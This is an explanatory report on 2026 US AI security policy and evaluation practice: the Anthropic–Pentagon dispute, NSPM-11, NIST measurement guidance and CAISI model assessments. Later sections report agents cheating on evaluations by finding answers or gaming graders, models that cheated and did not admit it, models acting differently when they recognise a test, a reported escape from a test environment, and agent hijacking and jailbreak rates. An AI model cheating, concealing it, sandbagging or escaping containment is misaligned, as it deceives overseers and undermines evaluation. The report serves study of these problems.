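Amodei answered that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI can do. The Pentagon thought the restrictions made Claude unfit, while Anthropic thought Claude's error rate made it unfit for autonomous weapons, one of the uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open. Testers could measure that error rate, but someone would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable in a weapon.

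Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different statutes. In the Northern District of California, the government relied on a procurement law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model is a fixed copy, and that Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

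The remaining issue was whether the government could trust Anthropic, which it tied to the company's criticism of it in the press. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. It also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here". By April, the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos.

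The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The argument over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

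The majority found that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, so it rejected the company's free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and that the department had kept buying from it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute didn't authorize the exclusion.

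Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of restriction. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it requires customers to agree by contract not to use Claude for others. The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contractual, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Tests of a model can't detect contract terms, but testers can find trained refusals by giving the model military work. The department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it, and the government didn't explain in the record why that was insufficient.

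The evidence on a hidden switch favors Anthropic, since the government stopped defending the claim. The worry about refusals is better supported, although the CDC's trouble involved the commercial version. Trust is the hardest part to judge. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to exclude it. The argument has some merit, because a buyer that can't fully inspect a product has to rely partly on the seller. But it has no obvious limit, since every frontier model is unpredictable and an official can always report a lack of trust.

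Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because the circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government looked likely to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves the exclusion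 under the 2018 act in place until a court acts on the petition.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a risk, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. It governs the AI that the "national security enterprise" builds, buys and uses. That term covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. A company that sells only to the public has no duties under the memorandum.

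Its definitions can be illustrated with a model that looks for missile launchers in satellite photographs. *Reliability* is the model's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so it should find the launchers in clear photographs of the kind it was built for. *Robustness* is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including conditions it was not intended to operate in, such as snow or a damaged camera.

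*Steerability* is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. For example, trainers could redirect a steerable model to look for radar stations. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's behavior and its effects, and to take corrective action. For example, an analyst could see that the model was wrongly flagging school buses and stop using it.

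*AI security* means protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, from design through deployment. It covers the whole "technology stack", including chips, data centers, training data and applications. The satellite model is secure in this sense if nobody has stolen it, corrupted it or knocked it offline.

None of these definitions covers models giving dangerous help to the public. If "secure" in Lutnick's phrase "secure to our national security standards" has the memorandum's meaning, the phrase refers to protecting models and excludes most of what the Center tests. The definitions also contain no numbers. They use phrases such as "as required" and "a level of performance," so someone else must set each threshold.

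They also don't specify whose objectives count. A developer can shape a highly steerable model before delivery, which is what the Pentagon disliked about Claude. The memorandum addresses this in a separate rule on suppliers, under which agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that the military depends on. The rule also covers disabling or degrading the system, and materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval.

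Klare links the memorandum to the Anthropic dispute, and the two are clearly similar, but the rule fits the dispute imperfectly. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't access a model after deployment, so it had no remote shutoff for the government to remove. A contractual ban on a use isn't a technical capability. A trained refusal is a harder case because it does prevent some uses, but the developer put it there before the military came to depend on the system. It isn't clear that the rule applies if the government knew about the refusal when it accepted the model.

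The rule makes the other requirements harder to meet. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, so agencies have a reason to want copies on computers that they or a contractor control. Each extra copy is another set of weights to guard. If the developer later discovers that the model exceeds its permissions, it may need the government's approval to change the model. Operator control then depends on the agency's ability to spot the problem and act.

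As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). They would then bind suppliers through purchasing, much as FedRAMP does. Losing that business would matter to several developers, since eight AI companies had agreed by May to put their systems on the department's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

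The orders most relevant to a future standard had a 120-day deadline of 3 October. Intelligence and defense officials had to develop guidance setting baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standardized methods for testing and evaluating AI, including methods for "conformity verification". Officials also had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and distillation. The help offered to companies included threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and staff vetting.

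A new policy on AI in national security systems, an updated directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex were due earlier, by 3 September. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials met these deadlines. White House officials review the security practices and test methods before publication, the methods may be classified, and the NSA only has to publish them "where appropriate". The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court.

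These orders are probably closer to the standards Lutnick talked about than the Center's six tasks are, because they combine required practices with a way of checking them. But they apply to the government's own AI, and Lutnick was talking about commercial systems.

Klare sees new guardrails in the memorandum, including a demand for rigorous testing and a ban on unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC took the opposite view, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The two are talking about different guardrails. The memorandum gives the government more control over its suppliers, but its ban on *unlawful* surveillance adds little because such surveillance is already illegal, and Anthropic's complaint was that the law allows too much.

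### Incidents before release

In autumn 2026 NIST published guidance from the Center called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It covers training and evaluation, which mostly happen before any customer sees a model. A rule that takes effect on release would come too late to address a model that misbehaves on the developer's own computers or a thief who copies the weights during a test. Evaluators also need to be prepared for incidents, since they may handle versions with the safeguards removed. Like the Center's other guidance, the practices are advisory.

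NSPM-11 defines incident response to run from preparation and detection to recovery. The incidents it describes are degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether deliberate or accidental. If a model under test broke out of its restricted environment, finished its task faster and leaked nothing, neither would have occurred. The definition also mentions malfunctions, and the breakout could be called one, but the wording fits a crashed server much better. A standard for operator control would need to count that breakout as an incident even though the model did its job well.

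### The cryptography findings

The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their research on cryptography and to confine later work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The Financial Times reported that unpublished findings at the two companies had caused the government's alarm. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, but the findings, which models had helped to produce, suggested that today's encryption might be broken sooner than people expected.

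When Faisal wrote on 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request. Two days later, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's effort to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports. How much the NSA asked for is therefore still in dispute.

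None of the five requirements fits this case well. The companies' own researchers were doing the work, so keeping attackers away from the model wouldn't have prevented the discovery. The discovery didn't require stolen weights, a backdoor or a loss of control, and the model may have worked exactly as its operators wanted.

The secret is an algorithm or a proof that might fit on a few pages. Deleting the model wouldn't remove it, and a person who had read it could reproduce it elsewhere from memory. Testing whether another model can find the same weakness would give some indication of how long the secret can last. But if that model found it, the testers would have produced another copy of the secret.

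Existing certificates don't help much either. A laboratory that validates a cryptographic module under FIPS 140 checks that the module implements approved methods correctly. If the mathematics behind an approved method turns out to be weak, every module that relies on that method has the same weakness, even if it is certified.

The case for delay is reasonable, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years and criminals would have immediate access to a published attack. But researchers in other countries and laboratories may well make the same discoveries. If they do, a pause at two American companies would give defenders less warning without keeping the weakness from anyone else for long. The NSA is also an awkward gatekeeper, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and secret weaknesses help it break them. A rule for such findings would have to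 specify who may read them and how soon maintainers of encryption software learn of them.

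## Standards for measuring what a model can do

Limiting the dangerous help a model gives requires a way to measure it. Measurement is the part of a national security standard that suits NIST best, and the agency published three documents about it in 2026. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated tests, NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics behind them, and NIST SP 2400-801 covers uplift.

An evaluation is valid if it measures what the evaluator claims. It is reproducible if a second laboratory that follows the same steps gets about the same result. Two models' scores are comparable if the difference between them comes from the models and not from how they were tested. A set of chess puzzles could give reproducible and comparable scores, but it would not be a valid measure of hacking ability.

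AI testing is still immature by these measures. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of AI 800-2, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In an automated benchmark, software, often another AI model, grades the answers. In January 2026, CAISI released draft guidance, AI 800-2, that covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective, but it recommends them to evaluators who are short of time, expertise or resources.

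*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and spells out the steps for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union.

An evaluator first decides what the test is for, because comparing two products requires different questions than judging whether one could help a criminal. The evaluator then defines the construct, the ability the test should measure. "Hacking ability" is too vague, but a laboratory can test "finding a memory error in an unfamiliar program within an hour, without the internet". The narrower wording also limits what the laboratory may claim afterwards. NIST lists this problem among the field's open questions because claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measured.

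A benchmark is saturated when all the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Even an unsaturated benchmark needs a baseline, because a score of 10% is impressive if specialists get 5% and poor if they get 90%. Automatic grading can also bias evaluators toward questions that are easy to grade, because software can grade a multiple-choice question about laboratory technique but struggles with a whole research plan. The International Network advises evaluators to check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgment.

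Evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way, but they don't always have to give every model the same prompt. Identical prompts show which model does better with that prompt, but testers learn more about what each model could do if they adjust the prompt to it. Adjusted prompts are usually more informative for national security, because an attacker would adjust prompts too. To compare the models fairly, evaluators then have to give each one similar effort, such as a week of work by equally skilled testers.

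Evaluators need to report how they ran a test as well as the score. The International Network asks them to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company serving it, the settings, the test code version, and whether the safeguards were on. The serving company matters because the same model can perform worse when a provider compresses it to save money. Results still vary somewhat even when testers set the model's deliberate randomness to zero. The best summary statistic depends on the purpose. An average describes typical performance, while someone assessing a risk may care more about the worst case.

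NIST has also drafted a method for organizations that want to build their own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method as having four stages. A hospital and an air force could each use it to build a test that fits their work, but nobody could then compare their scores. A standard that covers every developer would need more uniform tests.

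### DualChem

Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI for businesses and governments, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, on 28 October 2026. The benchmark was the first product of an agreement that Scale and the Center announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

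Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are dual-use, meaning the answers could help a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about synthesizing a protein, where the same process could produce a good or a bad material.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' judgments of each question's risk often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use.

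That last result is less worrying than it sounds, because much of ordinary chemistry is dual-use and a model that refused all of it would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, as Sehwag had expected. Refusals that don't follow risk or benefit inconvenience chemists and do little to prevent misuse.

DualChem measures both whether a model can answer correctly and whether it refuses to answer, and a single score can't represent both. If a grader counts each refusal as a wrong answer, a capable model with strict safeguards will score like one that can't answer the questions. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting accuracy and refusals separately.

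Sehwag also said the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, because a novice may not know what to ask or may be unable to act on a correct answer. The 67% score would also be easier to interpret alongside that of a trained chemist or a novice with a search engine. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

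### How much a score can tell

Suppose a model answers 67% of 600 independent questions correctly. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance, is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 71%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy.

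The interval is wider if the questions aren't independent. For example, they might come in groups of six about the same reaction, so that a model that gets one right will probably get the others in that group right. With a correlation of 0.4 within each group, the 600 questions provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the interval grows to about 6.5 points either way.

Picking the best model adds another bias. If 30 equally good models took the test and made independent errors, the highest score would on average be about 4 points too high by luck. DualChem's gap between 50% and 67% is too large to be luck, but luck could explain a two-point gap between the leaders.

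*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that a score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions.

The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from a model answering the same question differently on different attempts. Uncertainty in generalized accuracy also comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. The table continues the example of 67% on 600 questions, with the assumption that inconsistency on the same question causes about a quarter of the variation in the results and differences between questions cause the rest.

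| Attempts at each question | 95% interval for benchmark accuracy | 95% interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.0 points | ±3.8 points |
| 10 | ±0.6 points | ±3.3 points |
| 100 | ±0.2 points | ±3.2 points |

More attempts at the same questions soon make the estimate of benchmark accuracy precise, but they barely improve the estimate of generalized accuracy, which requires more questions. The usual formula, which gave about 4 points, suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows this with results from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also points out that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show a difference in generalized accuracy.

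A national security standard would nearly always need generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the 600 questions on the test. But there is no list of all dangerous chemistry questions to sample from at random. Experts pick the questions they think of, and if they overlook a whole type of attack, the interval won't reflect the omission.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical tool called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

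log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 2. The method is "mixed" because it estimates some quantities as fixed values and treats others, such as the difficulties, as random draws from a wider population.

When applied to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, the method gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check. If the assumptions are wrong, the narrow intervals may be misleading.

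The method also shows which questions are hard for models. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially difficult for the tested models, but the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how the models did. An expert panel therefore can't label some questions "dangerous expert level" and assume that a model that answers them correctly has reached that level.

Models can also behave differently on two tests even when their average scores are the same. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. NIST found that the models performed more consistently on each table question than on each logic question, but that their scores varied more from one table question to another.

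Two models with the same average score can pose different security risks because attackers can try again. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both score 50% on average. After ten independent attempts at each task, the first model will still have solved half of them, while the second will have solved about 99.9%. Hackers can often tell which attempt worked, so the second model is much more dangerous. Inconsistency also matters to a buyer who needs the right answer the first time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the Center to consider research on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

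### Measuring uplift

A benchmark tests the model alone, while an uplift study compares people who use the model with people who don't. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so the group with the model is unlikely to do better just because its members are more skilled.

The Center released the draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public can comment until 22 February 2027, so the advice may change. Meanwhile, anyone running a study has to choose the comparison group, the participants, the task and the measure of success, and each choice can change the result.

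Even the definition of uplift varies. FedScoop, reporting on DualChem, describes uplift as help beyond what a person already knows. The International Network compares people who have the model with people who rely on the status quo, such as an internet search. Suppose 5% of people complete a task unaided, 20% do so with a search engine, and 35% do so with the model. The uplift is 30 percentage points by the first definition and 15 by the second.

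The most useful way to decide whether to restrict a new model may be to compare it with the best model that anyone can already download, because a restriction would do little good if people could get the same help elsewhere. Comparing it with a search engine is still worthwhile, because a series of models could each add a little help and together add a lot. A study could make both comparisons by giving one group a search engine, another the downloadable model, and a third the new model.

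The right participants depend on the threat. Students with a basic knowledge of biology can stand in for novices, but they may be less determined than a terrorist, and they have less time. Participants also need practice with the model, because inexperienced users will get less out of it than an experienced attacker would.

Choosing tasks is the hardest part of testing in biology and chemistry, where researchers have to use harmless stand-ins. They may test the steps of a project separately, and small gains on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole project. If a project has five independent steps and a model raises the chance of success at each from 60% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 8% to 17%. But if the model can't help with one very difficult step, that step may still stop nearly everyone.

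The outcome might be whether people succeed, how long they take or how good their work is. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results. Otherwise they can try ten measures and report whichever one shows a difference.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework from older fields that splits validity into four parts: whether a difference is more than chance (statistical conclusion validity), whether the model caused it (internal validity), whether the task represents the ability of interest (construct validity), and whether the result would hold for other people and settings (external validity). The paper adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

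Repeating an uplift study is difficult partly because developers can change a model while the study is under way. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and describes possible solutions, including standard task libraries and evaluation systems that track versions.

Most of these problems would remain in a very large study, but small studies also give imprecise estimates. Suppose researchers put 50 people in each group, and the success rate is 20% without the model and 35% with it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 50), or about 8.8 points. The 95% interval for the uplift runs from about −2 to +32 points. This includes zero, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference.

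A developer could truthfully report that the study found "no statistically significant uplift", but the study's confidence interval also includes an uplift of 32 points, which would more than double the success rate. The study is too small to justify either reassurance or alarm. Researchers would need nearly 140 people in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

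Showing that a model is safe takes still more people. A standard could state the smallest uplift that matters, say 10 percentage points, and require the study to rule it out. If the model made no difference and 20% of each group succeeded, researchers would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of a confidence interval that stayed below 10 points. That is expensive, especially for laboratory work, but without such a requirement a developer could pass by running a study too small to detect an effect.

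Even a reliable result can go out of date quickly. In a 2025 study by the research group Active Site, AI models did not clearly help novices with biological laboratory work. A common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice was another cause. Newer models give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the study might well find that they help novices more. A standard based on such studies would need to specify how long a result stays valid.

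### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers might rewrite the instructions, provide better tools or allow more time for reasoning. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. This is a serious risk in security testing, because an attacker who puts in more effort than the tester may find abilities the test missed.

Testers who try harder to get good results from a model are less likely to underestimate it, but they can overestimate it if they are careless. A tester who tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the highest score will pick up some lucky results. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five questions to explore, 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the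 final score.

The split makes the final score less precise. If testers reserve 150 of a benchmark's 600 questions for the final score, the interval around a score of 67% nearly doubles, from about 4 to 7.5 percentage points either way. A laboratory with a small benchmark may have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one, or pay for more questions.

Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to do a task, but no amount of elicitation proves that the ability is absent. A failure may only mean that the testers couldn't get the model to do the task. A measurement standard that sets a minimum effort for elicitation would at least make failures comparable across laboratories.

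### Leaked questions and blind tests

If a model saw the questions or answers during training, it may remember them. Suppose a model would score 60% on a 600-question benchmark if it had seen none of the questions, but 100 of them were in its training data. If it gets those 100 right and 60% of the other 500, it will answer 400 correctly and score 67%. The usual confidence interval won't reveal the problem, because it only measures variation due to chance.

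Testers can keep the questions private, as Scale did with DualChem. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely available tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on similar work elsewhere. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions or repeat the results. Publishing a few sample questions and letting an independent laboratory inspect the rest would help.

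NIST offers another solution, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed it launched in July 2026 that uses data the models haven't seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the data would be exclusive to the program, which would grade models in selected areas. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A public agency can make scores more comparable by giving every developer the same test while keeping the questions and answers private.

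Blind questions can leak to a model's developer when testers send them to a model on the developer's servers. To reduce this risk, testers can run the model on their own computers or get the developer to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. They can also replace some of the questions each year. If a model then scores much higher on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, that would suggest a leak.

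### Cheating on agent tasks

An agent has more ways to get a misleading score than a model that only answers questions. It may be able to search the internet, open files and run programs, and one of those actions may let it find the answer without using the skill the test should measure.

NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, published in December 2025, describes two kinds of cheating that CAISI found in the records of its own past evaluations. In solution contamination, the agent obtains the answer, for example by finding a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

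The study shows that cheating happened in the government's own tests, but it can't show how common cheating is. CAISI had collected the records for other purposes, and the models tested and the number of attempts varied by benchmark, so comparing cheating rates would be unfair to some models.

Cheating leaves evaluators unsure how to correct a score. Suppose an agent finds 65 of 100 software flaws but looks up the answers to eight of them. It might have found those eight anyway, so its score without cheating would be between 57 and 65. Evaluators can report that range, or close the loophole and run those tasks again.

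NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted to cheat, and that the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked", as CyberScoop reported. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. When testers asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

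Evaluators can also prevent some cheating by disconnecting the test from the internet and other computers. This isolation protects outsiders as well. PYMNTS notes that AITE followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. But real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do. One compromise is to let the agent read ordinary technical documentation but block pages that discuss the test.

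A run in which the agent cheats is a bad measure of whether it can find software flaws, but it is good evidence about whether it stays within its operator's limits. Evaluators who delete such runs lose that evidence.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. It might follow the rules more carefully than it would for a customer, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. This is a bigger problem for evaluations of what a model tends to do than for most tests of ability, because a model that solves a hard problem has the ability whether or not it recognizes the test.

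The International Network counts a model's recognition that it is being tested as a threat to external validity, because the clues that reveal a test are unlikely to appear in real use. Good behavior in such a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by removing clues that the model is being tested, such as fake-sounding company names, suspiciously convenient passwords and tasks that no customer would request. They can also run the same task with and without these clues and compare the results. If a model misuses a password in 2% of tests with the clues and 12% of tests without them, the 2% figure is a poor guide to how the model will behave in real use.

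The International Network asks evaluators to report when a model expresses that it recognizes a test, and to discuss how this might affect the results. It also warns that a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it. Researchers are still working out how to measure that. For now, evaluators can partly check their results against records of the model's behavior in real use, if the developer and its customers agree to share them.

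## What the Center has tested and what it found

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Most of the results are not public. The detailed assessments CAISI published, between September 2025 and July 2026, were of Chinese models, which it compared with American ones.

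Those assessments mix four questions: how capable a model is, how easily someone can misuse or hijack it, whether it repeats the Chinese government's narratives, and how widely people have adopted it. Only the first assessment covered all four.

| Model and date of publication | Capability | Misuse and hijacking | State narratives | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, 30 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
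| Kimi K2 Thinking, 12 December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, 17 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, 23 July 2026 | Cyber only | Cyber misuse only | No | No |

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 in 2025

The first two assessments are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced the ones tested. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

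The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that CAISI also compared prices and found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login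 details.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A jailbreak can get a model to help its user harm somebody else, whereas hijacking turns an agent against its own user. The 94% may overstate the danger, because a model can respond to a malicious request with useless advice.

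The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the starting point was low. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

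In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but it did worse than GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40% on one of the two hacking benchmarks, but "modest" is a less accurate description of the other, where Kimi scored about 51% and DeepSeek 37%.

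In CAISI's political test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% when asked in English, and hardly any when asked in Spanish or Arabic. An English-speaking customer would therefore see much less of the problem than a single average would suggest.

Few people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking. After a month, it had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had after its first month, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Although Chinese models were on the rise, these figures imply that gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, got about twice as many first-month downloads as R1, or more.

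### The assessments of 2026

DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) checked this claim and found the model level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

CAISI used the ability-and-difficulty formula described earlier to combine the results into scores on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

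CAISI did find that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4 was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's price and performance criteria for the comparison.

Eleven weeks later came a fuller report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The report includes these scores, in percent:

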